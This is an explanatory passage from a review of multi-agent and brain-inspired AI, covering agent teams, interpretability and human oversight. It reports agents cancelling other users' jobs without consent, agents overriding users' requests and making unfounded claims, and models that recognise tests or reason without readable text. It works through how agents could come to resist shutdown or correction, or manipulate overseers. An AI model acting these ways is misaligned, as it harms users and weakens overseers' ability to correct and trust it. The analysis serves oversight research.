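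Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from studies showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others could. To look for this in agents, the researchers had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. On average across the models, single agents beat teams by 24 points, but the difference fell to 4 after a statistical adjustment for these behaviours.

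This is good evidence for the explanation, but it is not conclusive. The adjustment relies on correlations, and the model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, although it was instructed to count only behaviour it could support with a quotation. In the news task, the three behaviours explained much less. Laziness is also too simple an explanation for the coders' behaviour, because developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work whenever it sees fit can also do damage.

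The researchers then tried to repair the team. The table gives the average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
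| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Agents reviewing each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Having a lead seems to help because someone then tests the whole program, while the document makes every coder a little more cautious.

A higher score here does not always mean better judgement, since a program that treats everybody would catch every case but ignore the budget, so the researchers used the single agent as their target. All the models were Anthropic's, and the remedies may not work for others, though they did carry over to a different kind of work. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or lend on predatory terms, adding an independent ethics lead closed the gap for Claude Opus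 4.1, the model that showed it most clearly.

### One agent for each person

The nine agents in the sepsis task all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share something. They used 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
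- Four programmers want their corrections merged into a shared program before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is already full.
- Friends place a group food order or book a trip.

In each setting, the researchers compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome:

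| Setting | Coordinator | Team that could exchange messages | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging corrections | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Agents sharing the computing budget often did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a group can score well while behaving in ways that the users would hate. The remedy was an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. It worked best when told to rank jobs by value.

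When teams in the clinic failed to book a patient in time, they often had the information they needed. The researchers scattered the facts about some patients over several calls, sometimes from different callers. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. The agents tended to offer a later day because seeing the patient now meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5's teams also did better without messages (81%) than with them (69.5%) in the runs that allowed a comparison, though the agents without messages could still read shared patient notes. The best remedy was a set of plain instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit.

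These remedies exaggerate how well the teams compare with the coordinator, which apparently did not get the same instructions. In the merging task, the improved team received an order of priorities, while the coordinator had worked out nearly the same order by itself.

The group bookings often failed because the agent placing the order paid before reading a request it had been sent. One person in each group made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every completed run, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but the message had reached its working text before it paid in only 47% to 67% of runs. When the researchers repeated Opus 5's failed runs, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when payment was blocked until the agent had read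 its messages. Letting only a lead agent pay, which resembles the remedy for the computing budget, made almost no difference.

A better model of other people's intentions would not help an agent that pays before it reads its messages. Most of the successful remedies change the rules rather than the agents' internal design, as the village fine did in the stag hunt. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) takes this approach further. It lists five classic failures of human groups, including free riding and the overuse of shared resources, and reports four of them in the company's own agent teams. It also tests remedies borrowed from human institutions.

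However, someone has to be able to set the rules. Paliskara and colleagues point out that shared workspaces often have no leader, and suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. Yoshida and Man did something similar when they coupled two agents' drives. A useful experiment would test whether giving weight to others' welfare makes an agent release computing time that someone else needs more.

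### Copies that choose alike

A team built from copies of one model has an unusual advantage, since each agent can predict its partners by working out what it would do itself. But this doesn't help when the agents need to do different things.

In the main experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), language-model agents that received a shared warning kept avoiding the same road, which left the whole group worse off. People spread out more, and 129 of the 240 human participants averaged less than 60 minutes, compared with none of the agents.

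The remedy can be as simple as giving each agent a different number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services. Each agent saw a number, which was the same for all nine in some groups and differed between agents in others. With two of the models, agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers used the available capacity much better. For example, if every agent followed the rule "take service A if the number is even", all nine would choose the same service when they shared a number but would split up when they had nine different numbers.

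Two of Pitliya and colleagues' agents could face the same difficulty if both had theory of mind. The agents would need some difference to break the tie, such as a random number, an assigned role or a different history, whereas people already differ from one another in such ways.

### Language models in brain-like modules

Some researchers have combined the two approaches by arranging language models in a structure taken from the brain. Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Ida Momennejad, for example, built a planner from several copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions. One module divides a goal into smaller goals, another proposes actions, and a monitor rejects actions that break the rules. Other modules predict an action's result and estimate how promising it is, and an orchestrator determines when a goal has been reached. Each module corresponds to a function that neuroscientists attribute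 to part of the frontal cortex. The monitor, for instance, is based on the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that Jiang and colleagues silenced in mice.

The tests used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. GPT-4 alone solved about 11% of the three-disc problems, and the planner solved 74%. In the ablation tests, the planner made illegal moves again when the monitor was removed, and it solved fewer problems without the module that divides goals. Both modules evidently contributed to the planner's performance, and most studies of brain-inspired agents don't establish even that much about their components.

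It is harder to credit the planner's results to its brain-inspired design, because the planner makes many more calls to the language model than answering once requires. Srinivasan and colleagues also arrived at a similar arrangement from research on human organisations, when they gave one agent the job of checking the whole. The planner's modules cooperate with each other, but the planner has no partner with its own knowledge or interests.

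Project Sid, published in 2024, does study groups, running simulations of ten to more than a thousand language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. Robert Yang, a computational neuroscientist who founded the company Altera, led the team. Each agent has separate modules for memory, goals, social awareness, speech and movement, which run at the same time and at different speeds. This lets an agent dodge a threat while a slower module is still planning, but the agent may also promise one thing and do another. To prevent this, the modules send a limited selection of information to a central controller, which makes the main decisions and passes them back to the modules for speech and action. The design resembles the layered control of movement described earlier, with this bottleneck added.

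In one simulation, 30 agents in a village started with the same aim and gradually took up different roles, such as farmer, miner and guard. When the researchers removed the agents' social module, the roles were more alike and didn't last as long. In another simulation, agents paid a tax under a shared set of laws, and voted to change it after other agents campaigned for or against the tax.

These results are interesting, but the ablation does not isolate the effect of the brain-like arrangement. Removing the social module takes away both information about the other agents and a place to process it. The study lacks a comparison with an ordinary agent that gets the same information in one long prompt. The language models were also trained on a great deal of text about farmers, guards and taxes, so the villagers may have been acting out familiar patterns rather than inventing these institutions,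 which took human societies thousands of years.

### What the ordinary teams have not done

The proof projects are strong evidence against the claim that machines need a brain-like design to share work. Ordinary agents with a shared record have already worked in teams of a thousand on a task that divides into pieces a computer can check. Anyone who proposes a brain-inspired alternative for such work has to show that it is cheaper or more reliable.

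The question is more open when a partner does more than supply finished pieces of work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear reply, but struggle with lasting peers that have their own goals. Supporters of partner models and empathy expect their designs to help with such peers, but the studies of language-model teams did not include agents built that way. The two hybrids don't settle the question either, because neither the planner nor the villagers were compared with a matched team of ordinary agents on a cooperative task.

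These teams also did not have to move any physical objects. A Lean file stays where an agent leaves it, but people carrying a piano on a staircase must continuously adjust to each other's grip and balance. An agent that takes several seconds to answer a message would be too slow to help. The reflexes and bodily models that neuroAI researchers want to copy are more plausible ways to make such adjustments, although ordinary reinforcement learning has done well with other kinds of movement.

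This evidence also includes few unfamiliar partners. The Fermat agents and the sepsis teams were copies of a single model, so they were even more alike than the simulated cooks that trained together in Overcooked. Pairing agents from different companies, with different behavior and instructions, would be a much better test.

The group bookings come closest to requiring agents to form a goal together. The agents have to find an arrangement that suits people who want different things, without being told what the group should eat or how to share the cost of a house. At least one Opus 5 agent overrode the special request in 72% of these runs, and in 58% an agent made an unfounded claim about a person.

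## Can brain-inspired systems be understood from the inside?

Paliskara and colleagues could explain many of the failed group bookings because they could read the text the agents produced while working. Most of the brain-inspired agents in the earlier studies produce no such text. If a cook controlled by a spiking neural network walks past an onion that its partner needs, researchers have to work out why from the activity of the network's units.

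### Where the opacity comes from

The most common obstacle is that networks spread information over many units. Suppose two units in an agent's network encode its partner's distance, *d*, and the agent's own thirst, *t*. One unit holds *d* + *t* and the other holds *d* − *t*. A value of 5 on the first unit could mean a distant partner and little thirst (4 and 1) or a close partner and great thirst (1 and 4). Adding the two units gives 2*d*, so a researcher can recover the distance if they know which units to combine. Any large network can store information this way, brain-inspired or not.

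Researchers disagree about how often networks use a single unit for unrelated concepts. One well-known unit in an image model was active for both cats' faces and the front ends of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks combine concepts this way when they run short of units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately. These figures are preliminary, depend on what counts as one job, and come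 from transformers. In a reply on the LessWrong forum, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the work to transfer to the leading companies' unpublished designs, though perhaps only until fully recurrent designs become the norm, and many brain-inspired agents are already recurrent.

In a recurrent network, present activity depends on the past. If a unit keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds any new input, a value of 0.81 may mean that an input of 0.81 has just arrived or that an input of 1 arrived two steps ago. After 20 steps, the input of 1 has shrunk to 0.12, which can still change a close decision, so an observer who records only the moment of decision will miss the cause. Engineers also use recurrence in systems that aren't inspired by the brain. A transformer also retains information from earlier steps, but when it reasons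 in text, people can read part of that information.

Timing codes occur only in networks that send pulses. Suppose a unit sends three pulses within a tenth of a second, each in a different one-millisecond slot. There are 161,700 ways to place them, and a researcher who only counts pulses can't tell them apart. If the unit's neighbours respond to the gaps between pulses, the count misses the information in those gaps. A spiking network doesn't have to use timing like this. The leaky unit described earlier pulses more often when its input is stronger, and a count captures that.

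When a system keeps learning in use, explanations of it go out of date. Suppose a stag hunter hunts stag only while its estimate of its partner's reliability is above 3/4. After each hunt, it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 if the partner turned up and towards 0 if not. On Monday an inspector finds an estimate of 0.9 and reports that the hunter is loyal. The partner then misses two hunts, the estimate falls to 0.81 and then to 0.73, and by Wednesday the hunter is hunting hares. Zador and colleagues list the lack of such learning among the gaps in present AI. Closing that gap would make inspection harder. Engineers can also build ordinary networks that keep learning, but most deployed ones don't.

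Agents may also send each other signals that aren't in words. Suppose engineers give two warehouse robots eight numbered signals and reward them only for avoiding collisions. The pair may learn to use signal 3 before a left turn, while another pair with the same training uses signal 6. An overseer who has decoded the first pair's signals has to start again with the second. Ordinary multi-agent systems develop such signals as readily as brain-inspired ones.

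### A mind reader nobody can read

Freire and Verschure point out a paradox in machines with theory of mind. An agent may infer what others believe and want using an algorithm that nobody can interpret. People would then depend on its judgements without being able to check how it reached them.

An opaque machine may understand people who cannot understand it. People can seldom explain how they read each other's intentions either, but they have similar bodies and upbringings, so each can make a fair guess at how the other will react. Suppose a household robot works out that its owner is afraid of falling. It can use this to offer an arm on the stairs, or to make its own job easier by talking the owner out of going outdoors. The inference is the same in both cases, and for weeks the behaviour may look equally considerate. To tell the two apart, an overseer needs to know what the robot has inferred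 and how it uses the inference.

The paradox applies only partly to some designs. Pitliya and colleagues' planner stores its four sets of beliefs separately, so a person can look up the red agent's estimate of what the purple agent believes about an apple. Li and colleagues' spiking cook is partly readable. An observer can see that it gives one of its 12 personalities a weight of 0.7, but training produced the personalities without names, so the observer has to watch that personality cook to learn what it tends to do. Mon-Williams and colleagues' recurrent agents had no labelled part that represented a partner. The planner is readable because people wrote its structure by hand, which is also a reason to doubt that it could handle many more than nine tiles.

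### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand opaque networks, so their methods are an obvious place to look for help. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested several of those methods on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Another team had photographed the chip, mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors (the equivalent of a perfect connectome) and built a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a pulse.

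They knew that a good answer would describe how the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that can add them, and stores the result. It would also explain how transistors make up logic gates and how gates make up adders. A useful method should at least point towards this description.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent "cell types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
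| Remove transistors one at a time | Some seem necessary for a single game | They do simple jobs, such as helping to add |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the picture | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity over regions | Rhythms that look much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products |
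| Use one region's past to predict another's future | Some real links, and some errors | In Pitfall the method missed an obvious link between two stores of data |
| Summarise all the activity in six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

The removal experiment is the most like an ablation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that stopped some games but not others, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specific to a game. Similarly, if removing a unit stops an agent from waiting for its partner, that unit might represent the partner or do something more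 basic, such as counting steps.

Jiang and colleagues' ablation of "hold" and "proceed" units is better evidence than this, because removing the same number of other units had little effect. But the units were named for what they did in one small task, and it would be worth checking whether they do the same job in another.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains, and they don't think neuroscience is hopeless. They also point out that each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, which weakens their experiment. They expect that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study artificial agents can set up a similarly narrow test, for example by running two versions of a stag hunt that differ only in whether the partner can see the stag, and looking for the units that respond to the difference.

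The study also shows that prediction differs from explanation, since its simulation reproduced the state of every transistor without explaining how the chip worked. Neuroscientists are now debating a similar issue with AI models trained on large amounts of brain data, which Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, among others, released or began building in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. An overseer of a machine partner built from such a model would face the same question, however accurately the model predicted brain activity.

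### Explanations of nothing

Some analyses find effects that do not exist. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. If a researcher tests each of a network's 256 units for a link with the partner, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive each time, about 13 units should look like "partner units" even if the network has none.

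Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

For a cooperating agent, one possible baseline is an untrained copy of its network. Jiang and colleagues' agents received their partner's coordinates as an input, so even a random network would retain some information about them, and a good decoder could probably recover the partner's position. If the decoder is right 90% of the time on the trained network and 80% on the untrained one, training accounts for at most ten percentage points of its accuracy. Ablation is then needed to test whether the agent uses the information, and Jiang and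 colleagues did run that test.

### Reasoning in words and without them

Language models also consist of units that are hard to interpret, but many write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent writes "the partner is behind the hill, so it cannot see the stag", an overseer can check that claim. This evidence is partial, because a model may omit a step or justify a decision it has already made internally. The evidence is also getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

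Latent reasoning takes the text away altogether. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025, is a brain-inspired example that drew wide attention. Where a language model refines written words, this model refines its hidden state, the list of numbers it carries from step to step, as IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* explains. Sapient modelled it on the way the brain processes information at several levels and speeds. On ARC-AGI, a test made of puzzles with coloured grids, it works like this:

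1. The model receives a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle.
2. A fast module works on details while a slow module updates the plan. Both change the hidden state.
3. The model produces a draft answer, along with a score for whether to stop.
4. If the score favours continuing, the model makes another pass and refines the draft.

Sapient reported a score of 41% on the first version of the test, from a model with only 27 million weights. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder second version. It then varied the parts one at a time, as ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes. Few studies of brain-inspired agents include such thorough comparisons:

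| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Came within about 5 points |
| Two passes instead of one | Rose by 13 points |
| Eight passes instead of one | Doubled |
| Training only on the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set | Fell from 41% to 31% |

The two brain-inspired modules therefore contributed little, and even the remaining 5 points may partly reflect their extra computation. Most of the performance came from repeated refinement, especially during training. Models trained with more passes gained over 15 points even when they made only one pass on the test. ARC Prize likens this loop to the Universal Transformer, an existing engineering design.

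The loop matters for oversight as well as for performance. An ordinary transformer in the same loop also reasons without words, so a system can leave no written record even if its designers copied nothing from the brain. The loop, rather than the two modules, removes that record, so engineers who want a readable system can keep the brain-inspired parts and change the loop.

An overseer can look at each draft answer, but ARC Prize points out that "the underlying program remains implicit". For example, an overseer might see three squares turn blue between drafts without learning the rule behind the change. The drafts are also a poor guide to progress. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that answers don't improve evenly from step to step, so a bad draft halfway through is weak evidence that the final answer will be bad.

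Ren and Liu also found that the model can fail a puzzle with only one unknown cell. Its design assumes that the hidden state settles at a fixed point, meaning a state that further steps leave unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 leads towards 6, and repeating the operation at 6 gives 6 again. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to a violation of this assumption. Without a fixed point, further steps can move a model away from an answer it has already reached. Someone who had seen the model solve hard puzzles would be unlikely to test it on such an easy one, so the failure is a good example of what can go unnoticed in an opaque model. But Ren and Liu found and diagnosed it by studying the model's internal workings, which is some evidence that researchers can still investigate latent reasoning.

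The model solves puzzles alone, so none of this shows how latent reasoning would affect a partnership. But the model can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training, which is a bad sign for collaboration because a collaborator has to deal with partners it has never met.

### Agents that share internal states

Agents don't need to exchange messages if each can access part of the other's internal state. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (2025) explores joint agency among agents that use active inference. Each agent infers its own state and actions from those of the agents around it, and a simple form of group decision can emerge from these inferences.

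A toy example shows why such a group is hard to inspect. Three agents head in directions of 0, 0 and 90 degrees, and at every step each adopts the average heading of the other two. Their headings become 45, 45 and 0, then 22.5, 22.5 and 45, and soon all three are close to 30 degrees. No agent started with that heading, and an inspector who examined a single agent would find only a rule for averaging. The result depends on the starting headings and on which agents each one could observe, so the inspector needs a record of the whole group to explain it.

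Some shared states are easier for people to read than others. A person could lay the attention maps from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* over the scene, but the "collective mental state" in Zhao and colleagues' model is a list of unlabelled numbers. Language-model agents could in principle also pass each other internal activity instead of messages. That might save them time, but reading the agents' text would then not have been enough for Paliskara and colleagues to trace the failed bookings to unread requests.

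### What engineers can do that neuroscientists can't

Artificial agents are in some ways far easier to study than animals. Jiang and colleagues could record and remove any unit in their agents, which they could not do with the neurons in their mice. Researchers can also return a network to exactly the same state, change one number and run it again, but they cannot do this with a mouse.

This access allows a stricter test than ablation. Jonas and Kording mention the idea that people understand a part of a system when they can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. Someone who thinks hold units make an agent wait for a distant partner could replace them with a rule, such as "stay put while the partner is more than two steps from its port". If the agent cooperates as well as before, including with unfamiliar partners, the description is good. If it does worse, the units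 were doing something the description leaves out.

Designers can also give the parts of a system known functions. In a layered robot such as the iCub, an engineer can tell which module started an action. Homeostatic agents have a few internal variables with plain meanings, so an engineer can see without special tools that an agent's energy is at −0.5, or that its designers gave its partner's drive a weight of 0.5. This makes these brain-inspired designs easier to inspect than a single large network, but the advantage comes from modularity and has little to do with resemblance to a brain, since designers of ordinary systems can also use labelled modules and variables.

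Labels also don't fully show how a system works. Knowing what an agent is rewarded for doesn't reveal what it has learned to do. In Yoshida and Man's study, coupled agents that couldn't observe their partner's energy passed food far too often, which nobody could have read directly off the reward formula. A module's name records what its designer intended, which may not be everything the module does. If a researcher can decode the partner's position from the movement module, the system probably handles its partner outside the social awareness module too. Engineers can test for this, but they can't infer it from the modules' names.

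### Can a machine's own account be trusted?

The iCub can answer questions about its actions from stored memories, but how well those answers explain its behaviour depends on how closely they match the cause. Suppose the robot asks the name of a cube because its drive to acquire knowledge has dropped to 0.24, just below the threshold of 0.25. If it later explains that it wanted to know the name, the explanation is faithful because it is based on the same drive value that triggered the question. An engineer can check this by resetting the drive to 0.5 and replaying the scene. The robot should then neither ask the question nor report that it wanted to.

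A faithful memory can still contain errors. If the vision software mistakes the duck for the octopus, the robot will report that it picked up the octopus. Its account can also include guesses, such as why a person handed over the toy. An overseer would want the robot to distinguish what it recorded from what it guessed.

It is harder to find out why a learned network produced an output, because no stored number corresponds to its reason. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a language model's activations, the numbers inside it, with activity in a human brain, since both are hard to decode. The method of that name is meant to translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation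 into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

A description that leaves out something important should give a poor reconstruction. But nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being true or understandable to people. In principle, the two copies could come to use the word "harbour" whenever the original model represents its situation as a possible test. The reconstruction would be excellent, but a human reader would learn nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three models they evaluated. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented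 its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions are useful leads, but an investigator still has to confirm each one.

### Where interpretability stands

Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata's more hopeful view of single units may yet revive the goal of a complete explanation, at least for transformers.

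Tools have worked best on narrower questions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a network's activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) and describes probes that detect the signal in real time. Anthropic bases monitors for its own systems on tools that translate activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

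Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts at a language model's middle layers. It estimates how small changes in the activity there affect what the model later produces, and averages these estimates over many positions in text. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands may use "France" as an intermediate step without writing it, and the lens is meant to detect such steps. As *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises it, the main finding is that models have a small "workspace" of concepts they can put into words and use for multi-step reasoning, alongside more automatic processing. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activity into clusters and largely discard the poor ones. Their version detects intermediate steps more reliably.

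Probes would transfer to brain-inspired agents more easily than the autoencoder or the lens. The autoencoder needs copies of a model that can already write, so it couldn't be used unchanged on a spiking-network cook. The lens expresses concepts as words, but the cook has only six actions. A similar lens might show that the cook is about to turn left, but it couldn't express a reason such as "because my partner needs an onion". Probes need only recorded activity and correct labels, and a simulator supplies both. The researcher would also have to decide whether to give the probe counts of the cook's pulses or their exact times.

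Researchers have already examined ordinary recurrent agents in much this way. Mon-Williams and colleagues, for example, found information about each partner's speed inside their agents' networks. The main results for the spiking and homeostatic agents are game scores, survival times and ablations, which reveal less about what the networks represent. Yoshida and Man's set-up would suit a direct test. A researcher could train a probe to read the partner's energy from the possessor's network, compare it with a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network, and then alter the possessor's network activity so that the probe reads "hungry" when the partner is full. If the possessor then passes food, it acts on the information the probe found; if not, the probe may have found only a trace of the input.

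## What follows for human oversight

Using a probe to detect a partner's hunger from a robot's network is of little use until somebody acts on the result. Overseers have to predict what a machine will do, check what it has done, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it when correction fails. After an accident, somebody also has to work out who was responsible.

A care-home robot that helps a nurse lift residents out of bed might keep learning from every lift, manage its own battery, predict what the nurse and the resident are about to do, and adjust its grip to theirs many times a second. Supporters of brain-inspired design want machines with these features, but each feature makes some part of oversight harder. A system not inspired by the brain could have them too, so an overseer should care more about the features than about where the designer got them.

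### Predicting and checking a machine that keeps learning

Suppose the manufacturer tests the robot on 1,000 lifts before selling it, and it drops nobody. A robot that failed in 0.3% of lifts would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, so its true failure rate is probably lower. But the test is evidence only about the robot as it was then, and three months later it has changed by learning from a nurse who lifts quickly.

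How serious this is depends on what the robot is free to learn. The stag hunter described earlier kept revising its estimate of its partner's reliability, but its rule stayed fixed: hunt stag when the estimate is above 3/4. An overseer could therefore work out beforehand what it would do at any estimate. That would no longer be possible if the hunter could also change the threshold or learn new ways of hunting. A designer can preserve much of the value of early tests by letting only a few named quantities change. But this also prevents the robot from adapting in ways nobody foresaw, and such adaptation is much of what Zador and colleagues hope to get from learning in use.

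Alternatively, the manufacturer could collect each robot's experience, use it to update a copy in the laboratory and install the update once it passes testing. With 40 care homes, each with its own version, monthly updates would require 40,000 test lifts a month, and each robot would lag up to a month behind its nurse.

Checks in the care home can't easily fill the gap. Suppose the robot does 30 lifts a day and handles one in 500 badly, without an obvious injury, and a supervisor watches one lift in 20. The supervisor will see a bad lift about once every 11 months, and by then the robot will have changed again. People also tend to rely too much on a machine that has been right for months, which is known as automation bias.

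Simulations support part of this argument. Mon-Williams and colleagues' simulated cooks, which used recurrent networks, adapted mid-game when a different partner took over, so behaviour can shift quickly. It is an inference that a robot's safety tests would go out of date as quickly, and whether they would depends on how fast the designers let the robot learn.

### Correcting and stopping a machine that has needs

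A machine that has to keep its battery charged might seem bound to resist being switched off. Whether it does best to resist depends on how its designer codes "off". Suppose a homeostatic agent expects a cost of 0.1 per step for the next 10 steps if it runs on, which adds up to 1:

| What "off" means in the agent's reward | Cost of running on | Cost of "off" | The agent does best to |
|---|---|---|---|
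| An empty battery, costing 1 per step | 1 | 10 | Resist |
| The end of the count | 1 | 0 | Be switched off |
| The same cost as running on | 1 | 1 | Do either |

In the first case, resisting is worthwhile for the agent if the penalty for doing so is less than 9. In the second, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 1 to get itself switched off, which is also a problem if it is holding a resident. The third removes both incentives only if the designer knows what the agent expects. If the designer sets the penalty for running at 0.08 per step when the agent expects 0.1, "off" carries a penalty of 0.8 and the agent slightly prefers it. The agent's need for energy is the same in all three cases, so the incentive comes from how "off" is coded.

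With Yoshida and Man's reward, the incentive to avoid being switched off would also change over the day. An agent at −0.5 that is about to eat three meals would reach −0.2, and its drive would fall from 0.25 to 0.04, for a reward of 21. If switching it off stops all further reward, it loses those 21 points. An agent already at its set value would gain nothing by staying on. An overseer who tested the off switch only on a fully charged robot could get a falsely reassuring result.

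Coupling an agent's needs to a partner's, as Yoshida and Man did, can give the agent another reason to resist being switched off. Suppose a resident will incur a penalty of 1 per step for 10 steps without the robot's help and none with it, and the robot gives the resident's penalties a weight of 0.5. If switching the robot off stops the count for its own needs but not for the resident's, its total penalty is 1 if it keeps running and 5 (0.5 × 10) if it is switched off. The robot therefore does best to resist, out of something like concern for the resident.

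This calculation assumes that agents choose perfectly. Yoshida and Man's agents had no off switch to resist. Their uncoupled possessors were indifferent to the end of an episode, which fits the argument, but this is weak evidence about shutdown because the experiment was about sharing food.

Correction raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the overseer wants to cut the weight on the resident from 0.5 to 0.2 because the robot keeps helping until its battery runs out. Under the current weight, a future in which the robot helps less is worse, so a robot that can foresee the change and plan around it has a reason to prevent it. A simpler learner that doesn't know its reward can change has no such reason. Better planning may therefore make correction harder, although this too is an argument and not an experimental result.

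Even a machine that does not resist being stopped must be stopped safely. Cutting the power in mid-lift would drop the resident, so a stop command must make the machine lower the resident, let go and only then shut down. The layered control that neuroAI researchers admire could help. A designer could put the stopping routine in a low layer that never learns, so that it runs without waiting for the planner.

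### When the partner being modelled is the overseer

An agent that reads its partner well can use that ability against them, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller would accept any price above €60 for a wheelchair, and a buyer would pay up to €100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle on €80 and gain €20 each. A selling agent that can infer the buyer's limit could hold out for €99, gaining €39 and leaving the buyer €1. An honest mediator could use the same ability to discover that a deal is possible.

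There is some experimental evidence that training can teach agents undesirable behaviour. In Carauleanu and colleagues' simulation, the blue agent learned to lure a partner that relied on it, because its reward favoured this. The claim that a robot with a good model of people would manipulate them rests on analogy.

A robot that predicts people well may also predict which explanation will satisfy its supervisor, even if nobody trained it to deceive. The supervisor's feeling that the robot is cooperative is therefore weak evidence that it is. It is safer to ask the resident beforehand what they want to do that week, and later compare this with what they did. If a resident who wanted to go out every day has stayed in since the robot arrived, the supervisor should find out why, however considerate the robot seems.

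### Who dropped the resident?

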